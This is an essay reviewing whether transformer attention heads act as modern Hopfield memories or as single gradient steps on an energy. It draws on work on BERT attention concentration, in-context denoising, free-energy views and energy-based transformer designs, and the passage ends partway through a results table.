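If first-layer heads only average, a simpler mechanism should be able to do their job. Ramsauer and colleagues replaced these heads with Gaussian kernels, which assign weights by position alone. They place the N positions at equal intervals s_1, …, s_N between −1 and 1, and token i gives position j a weight proportional to

exp(−½ ((s_j − μ_i)/σ_i)²)

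Here μ_i is the centre of the token's attention and σ_i is its width. Training sets both, and they then stay the same for every text.

For 512 tokens, such a head has 1,024 parameters for its attention weights. An ordinary head in BERT-base has 98,304 in W_Q and W_K, or 96 times as many. (The advantage shrinks for longer texts, since the Gaussian head needs two parameters for every position.)

Ramsauer and colleagues trained a BERT-small with Gaussian heads in its first layer and compared its loss curve with that of the standard model. They conclude that the replacement "does not decrease the performance substantially", and a few lines later that it makes BERT more efficient "without sacrificing performance". They give no figure for the difference in loss and no results on other tasks, so readers can't tell how small the drop in performance is.

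The experiment also differs slightly from a test of averaging over the whole text, because a Gaussian kernel can learn to be narrow, and the head then attends mostly to nearby tokens. The loss curves suggest that the first layer can work without comparing queries and keys. That supports the survey's reading of class I, but it is odd support for the retrieval view, because a head whose weights don't depend on the text has no cue and retrieves nothing.

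### Concentrated weights are not convergence

The survey infers a type of fixed point from the weights of a single softmax. But the type depends on what happens when the update is repeated, and the weights from the first update can be a poor guide to that.

The earlier example of a metastable state used the patterns (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0) at β = 4. With the query (0, 5), the first pattern gets 98% of the weight, so k = 1 and the head appears to retrieve a single item. The new state is about (0.96, 0.20). The next update gives the first two patterns weights of 58% and 42%, and further updates converge to their average.

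Conversely, a head can appear to average all the patterns even when repeated updates would end near just one. With the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), again at β = 4, the query (0.1, 0) gives weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so all three patterns are needed to reach a total weight of 0.90. Repeated updates nevertheless end near (0, 1), although the query is closest to (1, 0).

There is a more general problem, even if trained heads avoid such cases. Heads with identical attention weights can have keys of different lengths, as the discussion of separation showed. If we make a head's queries ten times longer and its keys ten times shorter, k stays the same on every text, but repeated updates can end at a completely different state. After the first update the state is an average of keys, so it is a tenth as long as in the original head, and its scores with the keys are a hundredth as large.

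We can give the head a single fixed point near the mean of all the keys by making the keys short enough, or give every key with a positive separation its own fixed point by making them long enough. A trained model's actual matrices determine which kind of fixed point a head has, but nothing the model computes depends on the kind. We therefore can't infer it from the value of k.

The value of k mostly reflects how much the scores vary. Suppose the scores of 512 tokens, after division by √d_k, are independent draws from a normal distribution. For standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, k is typically about 315, 130, 35 and 10. Random scores can therefore put a head in any of the four classes, even though no key has any special relation to the query.

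The direct test would be to repeat a trained head's update. Ramsauer and colleagues report no such test on BERT, although their Hopfield layer for new networks can apply several updates. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) iterated trained attention until it converged. Retrieval accuracy fell to near chance, while the output of a single update retained useful information about the query. If that result holds for language models in general, the fixed points of trained heads do not describe the heads' function well.

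### Are averages a failure of retrieval?

A defender of the retrieval view can answer that the theory allows heads to return metastable states instead of single tokens, and that these states may be exactly what a language model needs. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) makes this argument, describing a metastable state as a richer representation that combines several patterns. It says that β has to be small to get this attention-like behaviour, and that the usual choice is 1/√d_k.

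The blog post *hopfield layers*, which explains the original paper, shows the difference with greyscale cartoon images. At β = 8, the network recovers one stored image from a partly masked copy. At β = 0.5, it returns several images superimposed. This is a failure for a memory that should return one image, which is why Santos and colleagues call metastable states undesirable. But a head that gathers information about a sentence may well need to combine several words, so I see no reason to treat averaging as a fault in itself.

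The reply weakens the claim, however. If a head may return one token, a few or all of them, then every set of attention weights fits some class, and the theory rules nothing out. To rule anything out, the theory must also require that the keys sharing the weight form a cluster. The BERT survey counts weights but doesn't measure the distances between keys, so it can't show whether they do.

A head can also divide its attention between dissimilar keys. For example, with two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and β = 4, the query (1, 1) gives each key half the weight. The average of the keys is a fixed point, but it is a saddle point, so repeated updates would move towards one key if the query favoured it even slightly. Measuring the distances between keys that share a head's attention would show how often this happens in practice.

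*Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024) uses the same count but more cautious terms. It describes heads with a small median k as "point-like" and those with a larger median k as "metastable-like", and it warns that calling input tokens "memories" is misleading.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (2022) objects that the patterns in a Hopfield network stay fixed, while the token vectors in a transformer change from layer to layer. The Hopfield theory fits translation models better, where one part of the network repeatedly attends to the finished output of another. The objection matters little for a single update, because the keys don't change during it, but it counts against treating a stack of layers as one memory settling into a fixed point. The paper adds that the Hopfield theory doesn't explain the learned projections or the use of several heads,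 and acknowledges that its own theory doesn't either.

### Concentration in newer models

The BERT survey dates from 2020. Most current language models are decoders, which process text from left to right, and their texts can be hundreds of times longer than BERT's. Newer measurements define concentration differently, so their results don't translate directly into the four classes.

At least one of them is consistent with the survey about the first layer. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025) measured attention over 100,000 keys, leaving out the first token and the most recent 2,047. For most heads, the top 256 keys accounted for most of the remaining weight, but all the heads in the first layer spread their attention more evenly. *ProxyAttn* (2025) found a mixture of very sparse and dense heads in a Llama model on texts of 8,000 tokens. The heads tended to favour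 the same tokens, particularly in deeper layers, and differed mainly in how sharply they focused on them. In Hopfield terms, this resembles several memories with similar contents and different values of β.

The concentration of attention also depends on the task. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) compared the entropy of attention weights with the share of keys a model needs to keep 95% of its normal performance. The correlation across task categories was 0.85, so tasks with more diffuse attention generally required more keys.

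Another reason a small k can be misleading in decoders is that many heads attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that this token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium. A head with 90% of its weight on the first token has k = 1 and would count as class IV, but it hasn't matched a cue to a relevant memory.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excluded such tokens and sorted the remaining attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the kind of token that received it, such as the previous token or a matching bracket. The median head gave less than a quarter of this attention to its most common kind. This makes it harder to assign each head a single function, although a head could still concentrate on a few tokens of different kinds.

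Some heads appear to specialise in retrieval. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters on long-range recall. Only a small subset scored highly, almost all in the later half of the layers, and the scores were consistent across texts.

Even these heads may retrieve well only when there is little competition from other tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examined six retrieval heads in one layer as the number of documents in the context grew to 10,000. The attention on the correct document fell from 82% to 0.18%. This share depends only on the log-sum-exp of the attention scores for the correct document's tokens minus the log-sum-exp for all other tokens. Multiplying the number of competing tokens by ten, with similar scores, raises the second term by log 10, or about 2.3, so the correct document's scores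 must rise by the same amount to keep its share.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) proves that k, the number of tokens needed for a given share of attention, grows in proportion to the length of the text if the exponentiated scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean. This supports the survey's use of thresholds that scale with N. It also means that a head with the same matrices and task can average over more tokens as the text gets longer, unless its scores also become sharper.

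## The view that one step is the computation, not a shortcut to retrieval

A head updates only once. This is consistent with the retrieval view because, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) also notes, one update ends very close to the fixed point when patterns are well separated. On this view, the single step is a shortcut, and running the network to convergence would do no harm.

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, disagree that the single step is a shortcut to retrieval. To explain why attention corresponds to one update rather than many, they present a family of tasks in which one update gives the best possible estimate and further updates make it worse.

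### In-context denoising

To build each prompt, Smart and colleagues draw a random distribution, such as a circle with a random orientation. They sample L + 1 tokens from it and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every coordinate of the last one, producing y. The model receives the L clean tokens and y, and has to estimate the value of y before the noise was added. Its loss is the squared distance between its estimate and that value. Because each prompt uses a new distribution, the model has to infer the answer from the context instead of memorising it.

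In Hopfield terms, the clean tokens are the stored patterns and y is the initial state. The correct output is a new sample, which on a circle or in a subspace almost never matches a stored pattern, so a network that retrieved a stored pattern exactly would almost always return the wrong vector.

Under squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible clean tokens weighted by their probability given y. Smart and colleagues derive it for three families of distributions.

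In the first family, the clean tokens lie in a random d-dimensional subspace, with variance v in each direction. The posterior mean is

v/(v + σ²) · P y

where P projects onto the subspace. The part of y outside the subspace is pure noise, so the estimate drops it. The part inside is a mixture of signal and noise, so the estimate shrinks it.

In the second, the tokens lie on a d-dimensional sphere of radius R, inside a random subspace of dimension d + 1. The posterior mean points in the same direction as P y, and its length is

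R · I_(d+1)/2(κ) / I_(d−1)/2(κ), with κ = R‖P y‖/σ²

where I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind. This ratio lies between 0 and 1 and grows with κ. A noisier query therefore gives a shorter estimate, inside the sphere instead of on it.

In the third, the tokens come from a few clusters whose centres μ_a all have the same length. If the clusters are very tight and cluster a has a share w_a of the tokens, the posterior mean is

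Σ_a w_a exp(μ_a^T y/σ²) μ_a / Σ_a w_a exp(μ_a^T y/σ²)

This is a softmax average of the cluster centres.

### Why the softmax gives the posterior mean

The softmax in the cluster formula comes from the Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule, a candidate x gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). Expanding the square gives

exp(x^T y/σ²) · exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖y‖²/2σ²)

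The last factor is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. If all candidates have the same length, the middle factor cancels too, which leaves exp(x^T y/σ²). The model doesn't know the prior, but the context tokens are samples from it, so a sum over them can stand in for the average over all candidates. The estimate becomes

Σ_j p_j x_j, with p_j = softmax over j of (x_j^T y/σ²)

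This is one attention head with β = 1/σ² and no other transformation. Smart and colleagues prove that its output converges to the Bayes-optimal estimate as the context grows, for any distribution on a sphere centred at the origin. They argue that requiring vectors of equal length is natural because many transformers normalise token vectors to a common length before attention, apart from learned multipliers.

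The subspace task breaks that condition, since Gaussian tokens vary in length, and its optimal estimate is linear in y. Linear attention, which uses the scores directly without a softmax, can compute it. A softmax head can come close by making β small. For small β,

Σ_j p_j x_j ≈ mean + β · (covariance of the tokens) · y

and the mean is near zero in this task. The covariance of the tokens is roughly vP, so the head computes a multiple of P y. A larger output matrix then makes up for the small β.

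### What training finds

The derivation shows that a head can represent the optimal estimate, but training might not find it. Smart and colleagues trained one-layer models with 16-dimensional tokens from random initial weights, using 800 prompts of 500 clean tokens each. In every task the two matrices ended up close to scaled identities, W_OV ≈ αI and W_QK ≈ βI. (Their layer has no separate division by √d_k, so β is the whole factor on the scores.)

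| Task | Optimal scales | Trained scales |
|---|---|---|
| Subspaces (d = 8, v = 2, σ² = 1), linear attention | αβ = 0.333 | αβ = 0.327 |
| The same, softmax attention | αβ ≈ 0.333, with small β | α = 1.607, β = 0.194 |
| Spheres (d = 8, R = 1, σ² = 0.1) | α = 1, β = 10 | differ from the optimum, with nearly optimal error |
| Eight clusters (variance 0.02, σ² = 0.1) | α = 1, β = 10 for very tight clusters | α ≈ 1, β ≈ 5.1 |

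The mismatch in the sphere task arises because the trained model and the theoretical optimum lie at different points in the same long valley of the loss. Smart and colleagues found this valley by scanning over α and β, and the product αβ is nearly constant along it. In the subspace task, the trained linear model performed only mildly worse on subspaces of other dimensions, given enough context. This makes sense because the optimal αβ = 1/(v + σ²) doesn't depend on the subspace dimension d.

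These weights translate directly into an energy. For a state s, it is

E(s) = ‖s‖²/(2α) − (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x_j^T s)

which is Ramsauer and colleagues' energy, apart from a constant, with an adjustable weight on the first term. Here a gradient step of size α, rather than one, cancels the old state and gives exactly the trained head's output. The implied step size is therefore about 1 for the clusters and 1.6 for the subspaces with softmax attention.

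### A case with two points

The smallest sphere has dimension zero and consists of two points, say +1 and −1. Suppose the context contains equal numbers of each, and the noise variance is 0.5, so β = 2. For a noisy query y, the softmax average of the two points is tanh(2y), which is also the exact posterior mean.

A query of 0.6 gives scores of 1.2 and −1.2, weights of 0.92 and 0.08, and an output of 0.83. A query of 0.1 gives scores of 0.2 and −0.2, weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and an output of 0.20. The second output is appropriately small because there is a 40% chance that the true value is −1 given that query.

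Repeated updates take the second query from 0.20 to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and eventually to a fixed point at 0.96, where the first query also ends. The updates turn a 60% guess into near certainty without any new information. For the query of 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.96 after one update, 1.54 at convergence and 1.61 if the head returns the nearest context token.

Averaging over all queries gives these errors:

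| Noise variance | β | One update | Converged | Nearest context token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At low noise, convergence is almost the same as returning the nearest token, and neither adds much error in absolute terms. At high noise, convergence fails differently. The two energy minima have merged, so every query ends at 0, the mean of the context, and the network would do just as well if it ignored the query.

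### What further updates discard

The second update goes wrong because it treats the output of the first as a new observation with the same amount of noise. The first update has already removed much of the noise, and its output contains no evidence beyond what was in the original query. Each further update therefore counts the same evidence again.

The subspace task shows this. With linear attention and a very long context, each update multiplies the state by v/(v + σ²), which is 2/3 at the trained settings. One update gives the optimal expected error, 5.3. A second shrinks the estimate again and raises the error to 6.5. With further updates, the state approaches zero and the error approaches 16, the same as leaving the noisy query unchanged.

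With softmax attention, β and the arrangement of the tokens determine where repeated updates end. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) gives βλ² < 2 as a condition for the energy to be strictly convex, and so to have a single minimum, where λ is the largest singular value of the matrix of stored patterns. The paper describes βλ² = 2 as the onset of separate valleys. This is exact for a context containing one +1 and one −1, where λ² = 2 and the valley splits at β = 1. But in general the condition is sufficient and not necessary, because duplicating every token in a context doubles λ² but leaves all the updates unchanged.

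Smart and colleagues show the harm of repeated updates by plotting the paths of queries on the energy landscape. One update moves a query to the Bayes-optimal estimate, while repeated updates can carry it to a distant minimum that doesn't depend on the query. For this plot, they report using 20 context tokens on a unit circle and a noise variance of 10, so β is only 0.1. At that β, Ramsauer and colleagues' condition guarantees a single fixed point for any 20 tokens on the circle. Repeated updates must therefore take every query to that point, which makes the plot an extreme case. At lower noise, repeated updates can instead end near one context token or at a metastable state.

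Even with weights trained for iteration, repeated updates can't beat one update on these tasks in the limit of long contexts, because the one-step estimate is already optimal. But that optimality depends on the loss. If the goal in the two-point case were to name the right point instead of minimising squared error, iterating to convergence at β = 2 would do as well as one update, because repeated updates never change the sign of the state. Copying one particular token may be a task of this kind. The result therefore shows that an energy-based head can do something more useful than retrieval, but not that retrieval is always the wrong use for one.

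*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* gives a more general argument against iteration, in two parts. The first is that the update depends on the query only through its dot products with the patterns, so it erases any component of the query that is orthogonal to all of them. This is correct, but the first update already erases that component, so the loss can't explain why one update is better than many. The loss isn't necessarily harmful either, since in the subspace task that component is pure noise. The second part, which does distinguish one update from many, is that queries that converge to the same fixed point lose whatever set them apart.

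### When the context is noisy too

The assumption that context tokens are clean is generous. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to every token and has the model restore them all. A single averaging step is then no longer enough, because the stored patterns are also noisy.

The method has two stages. In the first, every token repeatedly moves a small fraction η of the way towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on the distances between them. This gradually restores the clean distribution. In the second, a long skip connection supplies the original noisy token as the query, which makes one full update against the restored tokens, with β = 1/σ².

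The first stage also has to stop before it converges. Noise adds σ² to the variance of the tokens in each direction. For Gaussian data, the theory predicts that the first stage removes variance at a rate of 2 per unit of time, so it should run for a time of σ²/2, or about βσ²/(2η) layers. If it runs longer, it starts to remove genuine variation. In simulations with 5,000 tokens, this prediction held only for intermediate values of β. Large values made the tokens clump too early, and small values made them average over too much of the data.

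With two clusters, the full method approached the Bayes-optimal error as context and depth increased. Its advantage over a one-shot version without the first stage was largest when noise made it unclear which cluster a token came from. Depth has a use here that it lacked in the 2025 experiments, because repeated attention improves the memories. The final estimate still comes from a single update of the original query.

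### Attention as a step on a free energy

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, reach a similar one-step view from thermodynamics. They treat tokens as particles. If token j exerts an energy E_j on the current token and has a weight p_j, the Helmholtz free energy is

F = Σ_j p_j E_j + T Σ_j p_j log p_j

where T is the temperature. Minimising F over the weights is the same problem as maximising average score plus entropy, so the solution is again a softmax, here of −E_j/T. The minimum is −T log Σ_j exp(−E_j/T), which is a log-sum-exp energy with β = 1/T. The attention weights thus solve one minimisation problem exactly. The head's output then takes one gradient step on a second problem, which is to find the position of the current token that makes this minimum as low as possible.

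For the energy, Ren and colleagues use a spring, E_j = ½‖x_i − W x_j‖². Their theorem says that softmax attention with a residual connection is one gradient step on the free energy under three conditions:

- the current token x_i and all the vectors W x_j have the same length
- W_QK = W
- W_OV is a fixed positive multiple of W

A second theorem covers several heads. Each head must separately meet the same conditions, with the same multiple for all heads, and the energy is the average over heads.

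The equal-length condition makes the squared lengths in E_j constant, so the spring term reduces to a dot product. If x_i's length could vary, the gradient would contain x_i, and the step would shrink the old token vector as well as adding to it. If the lengths are only bounded, the head lowers an upper bound on the free energy instead. In either case the step generally changes the length of x_i, so something has to restore it before the next layer.

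Ren and colleagues also show that the free energy isn't convex and that its minimum generally has no closed-form solution, so a layer can't compute it directly. They present the gradient step as a partial move towards the minimum. In denoising, by contrast, the single step gives the answer, and the minimum isn't the goal.

A head's output can be the downhill gradient of some energy of x_i in every context only if W_OV is a multiple of W_QK (assuming W_QK has rank two or more). This is because the derivative of such a gradient with respect to x_i must be a symmetric matrix. For a head's output, that derivative is W_OV C W_QK^T up to a constant, where C is the covariance of the tokens under the attention weights, and it is symmetric for every possible C only if W_OV is a multiple of W_QK. The condition holds when both matrices are scaled identities, but an ordinary transformer doesn't enforce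 it, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that W_V is more flexible in practice.

An attention head can denoise optimally without taking a plain gradient step. If the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, with different strengths in different directions, the same Bayesian argument gives W_QK = Σ⁻¹ and W_OV = I, provided that x^T Σ⁻¹ x is the same for all clean tokens. The output of this optimal head would be a gradient multiplied by Σ. In their conference slides, Smart and colleagues list this kind of noise as future work, along with positional information, several heads and several layers.

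### From synthetic tokens to language

The 2025 denoising model is far simpler than a language model. It has one layer and one head, and its output replaces the query instead of being added to it. Its W_QK can also be a full identity matrix. In BERT-base, a head's W_QK can't be a multiple of the identity, because token vectors have 768 entries but queries and keys have only 64, which limits the rank of W_QK to 64. Smart and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter (2023), who observed that the matrices of trained heads sometimes resemble a scaled identity plus noise, though this leaves open how many heads do.

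A language model's task also differs. The next word isn't a noisy copy of the current one, and a head's output goes to other layers that may need something other than a posterior mean.

Some experiments do use text, but they test new architectures. Ren and colleagues trained models of 30 to 160 million parameters on texts of up to 256 tokens, replacing the plain gradient step with versions that carry momentum from earlier layers. The momentum models learned faster than standard ones at every size. A version based on Newton's method did worse than standard attention, and worse still without W_V. The momentum models leave W_OV unconstrained, so their success doesn't show that trained heads meet the conditions of the theorem. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* also reports improvements in text modelling from layers designed as single gradient steps,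 but these results don't show that trained heads meet the conditions either.

*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* provides more direct evidence about iteration. It reports that iterating trained attention to convergence ruined its retrieval accuracy, and that iteration also failed when the model was trained specifically to use the fixed point. The second result counters the objection that iteration looks bad only because the weights were tuned for one step.

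A second pass did help when it used its own projections and attended to the difference between the layer's input and the first pass's output. On 10-million-token samples of WikiText-103 and OpenWebText, this lowered perplexity by 6.0% and 5.6%, respectively. The change adds about 18% to the parameter count, but the modified model also beat a standard model widened to the same size. A layer can therefore benefit from more computation than one attention step, even if repeating the same step is a bad way to add it.

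## The view that an energy must be built into the architecture

The denoising account needs an energy to explain only a single step. In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) want every step of a network to lower the same energy until its tokens stop changing, as in Hopfield's original model. They see no reason to expect this of an ordinary transformer, even one that repeats the same layer, so they start from an energy and derive the layers from it. On this view, the correspondence with Hopfield networks is mainly a guide to designing new architectures, because nothing guarantees that an ordinary head lowers an energy.

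### When a head lowers its own energy

Consider one token x_i, and hold the tokens it attends to fixed. The log-sum-exp part of its energy is

E(x_i) = −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x_i^T W_QK x_j)

A gradient step of size γ adds γ W_QK Σ_j p_j x_j to the token, while the head adds W_OV Σ_j p_j x_j. As in Ren and colleagues' theorem, these updates are equal for every input only if W_OV = γ W_QK. If W_OV is a negative multiple of W_QK, the head moves the token up the energy gradient instead of down it.

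A head can also lower the energy without following its gradient exactly. Let m stand for the average Σ_j p_j x_j. With the other tokens fixed, E is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the current token. This gives

E(x_i + W_OV m) ≤ E(x_i) − m^T W_QK^T W_OV m

The head therefore can't raise its energy if m^T W_QK^T W_OV m is never negative. This holds when W_OV is a positive multiple of W_QK, and more generally when W_OV = η W_QK for a matrix η that never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees.

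In the three-pattern example from the derivation of the update, the fixed tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the current token is (0.8, 0.3), β is 4 and W_QK is the identity. The average m is (0.88, 0.12). The energy starts at −0.832, which is lower than before because this version has no quadratic term.

| W_OV | Token after the update | Energy after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1.68, 0.42) | −1.680 |
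| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (0.68, 1.18) | −1.210 |
| Minus the identity | (−0.08, 0.18) | −0.356 |

All three heads start with the same attention weights. The third subtracts what it attends to, and its energy goes up. An ordinary transformer can learn any of the three.

The energy also doesn't depend on most of what a head can write, because x_i enters it only through the query W_Q x_i, and in BERT-base W_Q reduces 768 numbers to 64. A head that writes only in the 704 directions that W_Q discards leaves its own energy unchanged, however useful its output is to later layers. Even if trained heads rarely raised their energies, that wouldn't show that their function is to lower them.

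### Normalisation in place of the quadratic term

Ren and colleagues interpret a transformer's residual connection as the current solution of an optimisation problem, to which attention adds a correction. Layer normalisation then limits the token's length in place of a quadratic term, which the transformer lacks.

In many current models, a head takes as input g, a copy of x rescaled to a standard length. Since this length is fixed, ½ g^T g is constant and we can drop it from the energy. The scores also can't grow without limit, so the remaining log-sum-exp term has a lower bound.

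This creates a mismatch, because the gradient is taken with respect to g but the head adds its output to x. The mismatch is harmless if the normalisation only rescales x, because the step turns the token towards the downhill direction and the next normalisation discards any change in length. If W_OV is a positive multiple of W_QK and the other tokens stay fixed, the energy can't rise, whatever the size of the step.

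However, a head that rotates the gradient can raise the energy. Suppose the current token and the only other token are both (1, 0), and W_QK is the identity. The energy is then −1, the lowest possible for a token of length one. A head whose W_OV is a quarter turn adds (0, 1) to the current token. The energy stays at −1 without normalisation, but normalising the token gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the energy to −0.71.

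In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. Their heads have W_OV = α_h η W_QK, where α_h is a learned weight for each head and all heads share the matrix η. Without normalisation, η only has to satisfy the 90-degree condition. With normalisation, the only fixed η they find that guarantees descent is cΓ, where c is a positive number and Γ contains the multipliers that normalisation layers learn for each coordinate. If we absorb those multipliers into the other matrices, W_OV is again proportional to W_QK.

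### When the keys move too

So far the other tokens have stayed still. In a real layer, all tokens change at once, and each one serves both as a query and as a key for others. Hoover and colleagues therefore define one energy for the whole set of tokens:

E = −(1/β) Σ_i log Σ_{j≠i} exp(β x_i^T W_QK x_j)

Let p_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j. The downhill direction for token i is now

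Σ_j p_ij W_QK x_j + Σ_j p_ji W_QK^T x_j

The first term is attention with W_OV = W_QK. The second arises because x_i also appears in the energy as a key. It pulls token i towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it, and ordinary attention has no such term. Hoover and colleagues call this term the main difference between their model and modern Hopfield networks, where the keys must stay constant if the update is repeated.

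Without the second term, an update can raise the energy. For example, take two tokens, both at (1, 0), that attend only to each other, and let W_QK turn any vector (a, b) into (2b, −a). The energy starts at 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first term alone moves both tokens to (1, −0.1), and the energy rises to 0.2. Using both terms moves them to (1, 0.1) instead, and the energy falls to −0.2.

The example depends on W_QK being asymmetric. If W_QK is symmetric, we can use a different energy,

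F = −Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i^T W_QK x_j)

Each pair of tokens appears twice in this sum, once with each token as the query, and the two contributions to the gradient are equal. The gradient for token i therefore points exactly along the first term. Ordinary attention with W_OV = W_QK lowers F if its steps are small, although the effective step size varies from token to token. So in a model where tokens attend in both directions, the missing term rules out a shared energy only if W_QK is asymmetric, which we can measure in trained heads.

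Hu, Zou and Xu (2025), in *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth*, get a symmetric W_QK by using a single matrix for queries, keys and values. They keep both terms of the gradient but reverse the sign of the energy so that tokens push each other apart, because if every token moved towards every other, all would end up in one place. They report that their model uses fewer parameters than a standard transformer and gets comparable or better results on tasks such as Sudoku and filling in masked images.

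Their attention layers are therefore meant to raise the kind of energy that Hoover and colleagues' layers lower. If both designs work, we can't infer from good performance which energy an ordinary head lowers, or whether it lowers one at all.

### One energy per position

A left-to-right language model can't use the second term. It would update each token using the later tokens that attend to it, which would give the model information about the words it is supposed to predict. Dehmamy and colleagues note that simply masking out later tokens breaks the Energy Transformer's guarantee.

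Their solution is to give each position its own energy. Token i's energy depends on its own vector, x_i, and on earlier tokens, and the model lowers it by changing only x_i. The sum in this energy leaves out token i itself, so x_i is never a key and no key-side term is missing.

The earlier tokens are still moving while this happens, so a token's energy can rise for a while. Dehmamy and colleagues argue that it must eventually fall. Nothing else affects the first token, so its energy decreases until the token settles. After that, the second token's energy can only decrease, and so on through the text. Dehmamy and colleagues trained a model on nested list arithmetic with η set to the identity and ran it for 30 steps. In every trajectory, the energy ended lower than it started, although some tokens' energies rose on the way.

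The argument assumes that steps are very small and that the same block runs repeatedly. An ordinary transformer with 12 different layers has a different energy in each layer, and it stops after the twelfth whether or not its state has converged.

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* avoids the problem of moving tokens by holding them fixed within a layer. Each position updates its own copy of its vector, while the tokens it attends to stay as they were at the start of the layer. The concavity argument above then applies exactly to the attention part, so a layer with tied matrices lowers its energy even if it takes large steps. But the next layer has different matrices and a different energy, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole network.

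An explicit energy could have practical uses, such as letting a model stop early once a token's energy stops falling. Dehmamy and colleagues concede that this would be unreliable in their model, because a token's energy doesn't fall steadily when tokens move in parallel. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) runs their architecture for six steps and tests whether the energy at intermediate steps predicts how long people take to read.

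### Repeating one block until it settles

The Energy Transformer replaces a stack of layers with a single block that runs repeatedly. Its attention part has query and key matrices but no separate value matrix. The values come from the energy's gradient, and in its first term they are W_QK x_j. A second Hopfield network replaces the usual feed-forward layer. It processes each token separately, and its stored patterns are learned weights instead of other tokens.

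The two parts run in parallel, so the total update is the gradient of the sum of their energies. In ordinary GPT models they run one after the other. *YuriiFormer* (2026) interprets that order as a splitting scheme, an optimisation method that takes a step on one energy and then a step on another.

Hoover and colleagues first trained the model to restore images from ImageNet with half of their 16 × 16 pixel patches masked. After 12 steps, it reproduced textures such as dog fur well but made mistakes with larger structures, such as failing to restore both eyes of a white dog. Early in the process, almost all the useful changes to masked patches came from attention, which brought in information from visible patches. Later, the changes came mainly from the stored patterns, which sharpened the result. They had designed the two energies to divide the work in this way.

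They then tested the model on finding anomalous nodes in graphs, such as fake reviews on Yelp and suspicious accounts in financial transactions. Four datasets, two training set sizes and two accuracy measures gave 16 comparisons. The Energy Transformer had the best score in 11 of them and beat a Graph Transformer, the most relevant baseline, in all 16. With 40% of nodes used for training, its macro-F1 score (an average over the two classes) was 71.5 against 68.7 on Yelp, and 83.5 against 68.2 on a social network dataset.

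It had the highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets for classifying whole graphs, mostly molecules and proteins. Some margins were large. On one enzyme dataset, its accuracy was 99.8%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method. For this task, Hoover and colleagues used several blocks in sequence, so the network as a whole no longer repeated a single update as the original design did.

These results show that a network with a built-in energy can perform well. They are weaker evidence of how much performance is lost by giving up a free value matrix, because the Energy Transformer also differs from the models it was compared with in its feed-forward part, its repeated block and its extra gradient term. The extra term doubles the computation in attention, but the model needs less memory for its parameters than an ordinary transformer.

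### Tied weights in language models

Causal Energy Minimization tests the tying more directly by setting W_V = W_K and W_O = W_Q^T, so W_OV equals W_QK and a head has two matrices instead of four. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* compares such models with ordinary Llama-style models of 86 to 162 million parameters. The two models in each pair had the same dimensions and trained on the same amount of text.

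With one step per layer, tying had only a small effect on test perplexity. It removed about half of the attention parameters, which in the largest of these models is 18 million of the model's 162 million parameters (11%).

Two steps per layer did better than one, and with two, tied attention could beat the Llama baseline with fewer parameters. Running an ordinary attention layer twice brought no benefit and sometimes made the model worse. Three or more steps didn't consistently improve on two. In *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*, by contrast, repeating attention failed even when the model was trained for it, but that experiment ran the update to convergence, and two steps can help even if the fixed point isn't useful.

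Some of the good performance comes from a diagonal matrix rather than from the energy, though. The best versions add this matrix to W_Q^T W_K, which lets a head compare all coordinates of two tokens directly instead of only their projections to between 56 and 84 dimensions. The addition was essential for good performance in the ablation, and ordinary heads have no equivalent.

The models also encode word order differently from Llama. Llama uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions. The score of two tokens then depends on a different matrix for each distance between them:

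x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K x_j

where R_{j−i} is the rotation for that distance. A gradient step would have to write W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K x_j, so each attended token would need a different output matrix depending on how far away it is. An ordinary head has a single W_OV for all distances, and in general it can't match them all. Causal Energy Minimization avoids this by adding a number to the score for each distance, which changes the attention weights but not the vectors that the head averages. In a model with rotary embeddings, then, the condition W_OV ∝ W_QK isn't just something that training might miss, because W_QK is no longer a single matrix.

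Dehmamy and colleagues trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured validation loss (lower is better). Their experiments make it possible to separate the performance lost by repeating one block instead of using different layers from the performance lost by deriving that block from an energy.

| Model | Same width: parameters | Same width: loss | Similar size: parameters | Similar size: loss |
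|---|---|---|---|---|
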